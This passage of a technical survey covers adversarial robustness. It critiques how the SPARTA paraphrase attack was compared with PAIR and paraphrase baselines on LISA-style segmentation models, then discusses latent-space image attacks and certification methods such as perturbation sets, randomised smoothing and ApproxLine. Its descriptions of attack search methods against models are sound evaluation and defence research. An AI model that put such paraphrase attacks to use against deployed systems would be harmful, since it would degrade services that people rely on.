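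SPARTA scored highest on all six models with LLMSeg-40k and on four of the six with ReasonSeg. PAIR scored highest on the other two, clearly on LISA++ but by a negligible margin on the explanatory version of LISA-7B.

The baselines had far fewer attempts than SPARTA. Zinkovich and colleagues gave PAIR ten rounds of revision, which they describe as matching SPARTA's iterations, although their settings list 100 iterations for SPARTA. If both numbers are right, SPARTA queried the target about 320 times as often as PAIR. SPARTA could also be scored on the best of up to 100 saved candidates, while the simple paraphrase baseline had only one.

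On LISA-7B with LLMSeg-40k, this baseline's single ordinary paraphrase lowered the IoU by at least 5% for 30.9% of questions, compared with 48.7% for SPARTA. If a second paraphrase had the same, independent chance of success, at least one of the two would succeed 52% of the time. The real figure would be lower because attempts on the same question aren't independent. But without a baseline that draws many ordinary paraphrases and keeps the one that lowers the IoU most, one can't tell how much of SPARTA's advantage comes from its guided search and how much from trying more paraphrases.

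The results are still good evidence that these models are sensitive to wording, since even unoptimised paraphrases often reduced their performance. They don't show that SPARTA would reliably flip an entailment classifier. The search can use small drops in mask quality as a guide, but an entailment label on its own provides no such gradual signal.

### Limiting the output instead of the code

A limit on distance in a latent space doesn't directly limit how much the decoded result changes. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the change in the decoded picture. The method alters an image's code in the pretrained autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and penalises every pixel that changes by more than 16/255 of its full range.

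The attack uses one classifier's gradients to make images, which are then tested on other classifiers. With gradients from ResNet-50, the images fooled nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best earlier attack. So a structured latent space can help an attack even under a limit on the output.

The same objection applies to $\Delta z$. Text has no equivalent of a pixel limit, so a limit on the output would have to come from a similarity model, a paraphrase filter or a person.

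### What a certificate would prove

A failed search doesn't prove that a neighbourhood contains no failures. A certificate would be a proof that the prediction stays the same everywhere in a neighbourhood. In Zhao, Dua and Singh's setting, it would establish that

$$f(D(G(z))) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z - z' \rVert \le r,$$

where $z'$ is the inverted point and $r$ is a chosen radius. Then no natural adversary could have a latent distance of $r$ or less. The radius would be a lower bound on $\Delta z$.

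Such a proof is worth having only if the neighbourhood contains the right things. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, worked on this question for images. They start from pairs $(x, \tilde{x})$ in which $\tilde{x}$ is a real altered version of $x$, such as the same scene under different lighting. A generator $g$ learns to turn $x$ and a latent vector $z$ into altered versions, and the perturbation set is

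$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \lVert z \rVert \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

They define two tests of the quality of the set $S(x)$. The necessary subset property requires $S(x)$ to contain something close to the real altered image $\tilde{x}$. The sufficient likelihood property requires random draws from $S(x)$ to give $\tilde{x}$ a high enough probability. They prove that a conditional variational autoencoder has both properties if its training loss is low enough.

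Both tests check whether the set covers real alterations, but neither excludes false ones. A generator that could produce every possible image would satisfy the necessary subset property perfectly. The likelihood test discourages such a generator because it would spread probability too thinly, but the test still allows some images that no longer match the label of $x$.

Their way of choosing $\epsilon$ would be useful for text. For images with common corruptions such as fog and blur, they measured the lengths of the latent vectors of real altered images and set the radius at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. At the middle radius, a classifier trained against the learned set kept 66.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 37.2% for one trained directly on corrupted images. A text version could encode pairs of sentences that people had judged equivalent and choose a radius that covered,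 say, half of them. This would tie the radius to human judgements, but one would still have to check how many non-equivalent sentences fell inside it.

Wong and Kolter obtained certificates with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote among the classifier's answers. If the majority is large enough, the vote can't change within a certain radius. This guarantee for the vote holds with high statistical confidence. Smoothing can make a new system more robust, but it doesn't certify the original classifier's individual answers.

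#### Following a line through the decoder

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, certified existing classifiers. They consider every point on the straight line between the codes of two images. Their system, ApproxLine, follows this line through each layer of the decoder and then of the classifier. ReLU layers, which replace negative numbers with zero, bend the line into a chain of shorter segments. Following every segment exactly can exhaust a computer's memory, so ApproxLine encloses some groups of small segments in boxes. A box may include points that the line never reaches, but if the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box, it gives that answer for the segments inside.

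In the worked example, the line becomes four segments that hold 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of its points. A ReLU layer then bends two of them, making six segments. ApproxLine puts the first five, which hold 60% of the points, into one box. After the last layer, the whole box lies on the class 1 side of the decision boundary, but part of the remaining segment does not. The share of points labelled class 1 is therefore at least 60%, whereas a random sample could only estimate it.

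The method handled a decoder with 74,128 neurons and a facial-attribute detector with 24,676. In one test, Mirman and colleagues moved along a line between a face and its mirror image, which makes the head appear to turn, and proved that at least 32 of the 40 detected attributes stayed correct along the whole line. In another, they added a moustache. The detector's output for "no beard" changed at some points, and they proved that the share of points where it stayed the same was between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

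A line is much easier to certify than the neighbourhood of a sentence. A segment starting at $z'$ covers one direction in a 100-dimensional noise space, and certifying a thousand segments would still leave almost all of the surrounding ball unexamined. Simpler methods that enclose a whole region at once tend to include too much, and Mirman and colleagues found that several of them couldn't prove anything about their decoders, partly because the enclosing region contained meaningless blends of the two images.

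#### Certifying decoded sentences

One part of the problem would be easier for text, because the infinitely many points in a ball in noise space decode to a finite number of sentences. If the tester could list all of these sentences, they could query the classifier with each one and get an exact answer without access to the classifier's weights. They would need to analyse only the generator and decoder, which they already have.

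It is hard to prove that the list is complete. Each word that an LSTM decoder picks affects the next, so a proof would require finding every point at which some word choice changes and following every resulting sentence to its end. ApproxLine's method of splitting lines also relies on functions being piecewise linear, but LSTMs use smooth ones. Even in a small ball, the number of sentences could be very large.

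Even a complete proof would cover only what the generator can produce within the chosen radius. Zhao, Dua and Singh's model was trained on captions of at most ten words, so it may be unable to produce many longer paraphrases. Other paraphrases may fall outside the radius because the encoder gave them distant codes. The certificate would still hold if the classifier failed on any of these paraphrases. By contrast, one can list and inspect the allowed replacements in a word-substitution attack, so it is clear what a certificate for them covers.

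The ball may also contain sentences with a different correct answer, and a certificate would then prove that the classifier is wrong on them. Suppose the premise is the sentence about dogs on a deserted beach, and the ball around it includes a sentence that puts them in a grassy field. A classifier could be certified on this ball only if it gave the same answer for both places.

A useful certificate would therefore need human labels for the sentences it covers. If the list were short enough, annotators could label every sentence, and the test could check whether the classifier labels each one correctly instead of whether it gives them all the same label. For longer lists, annotators could label a random sample. If they gave all 300 sentences in a sample the original label, one could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the sentences on the list had a different one. The certificate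 would still prove what the classifier predicts for every sentence on the list, but the evidence that those predictions are correct would be statistical.
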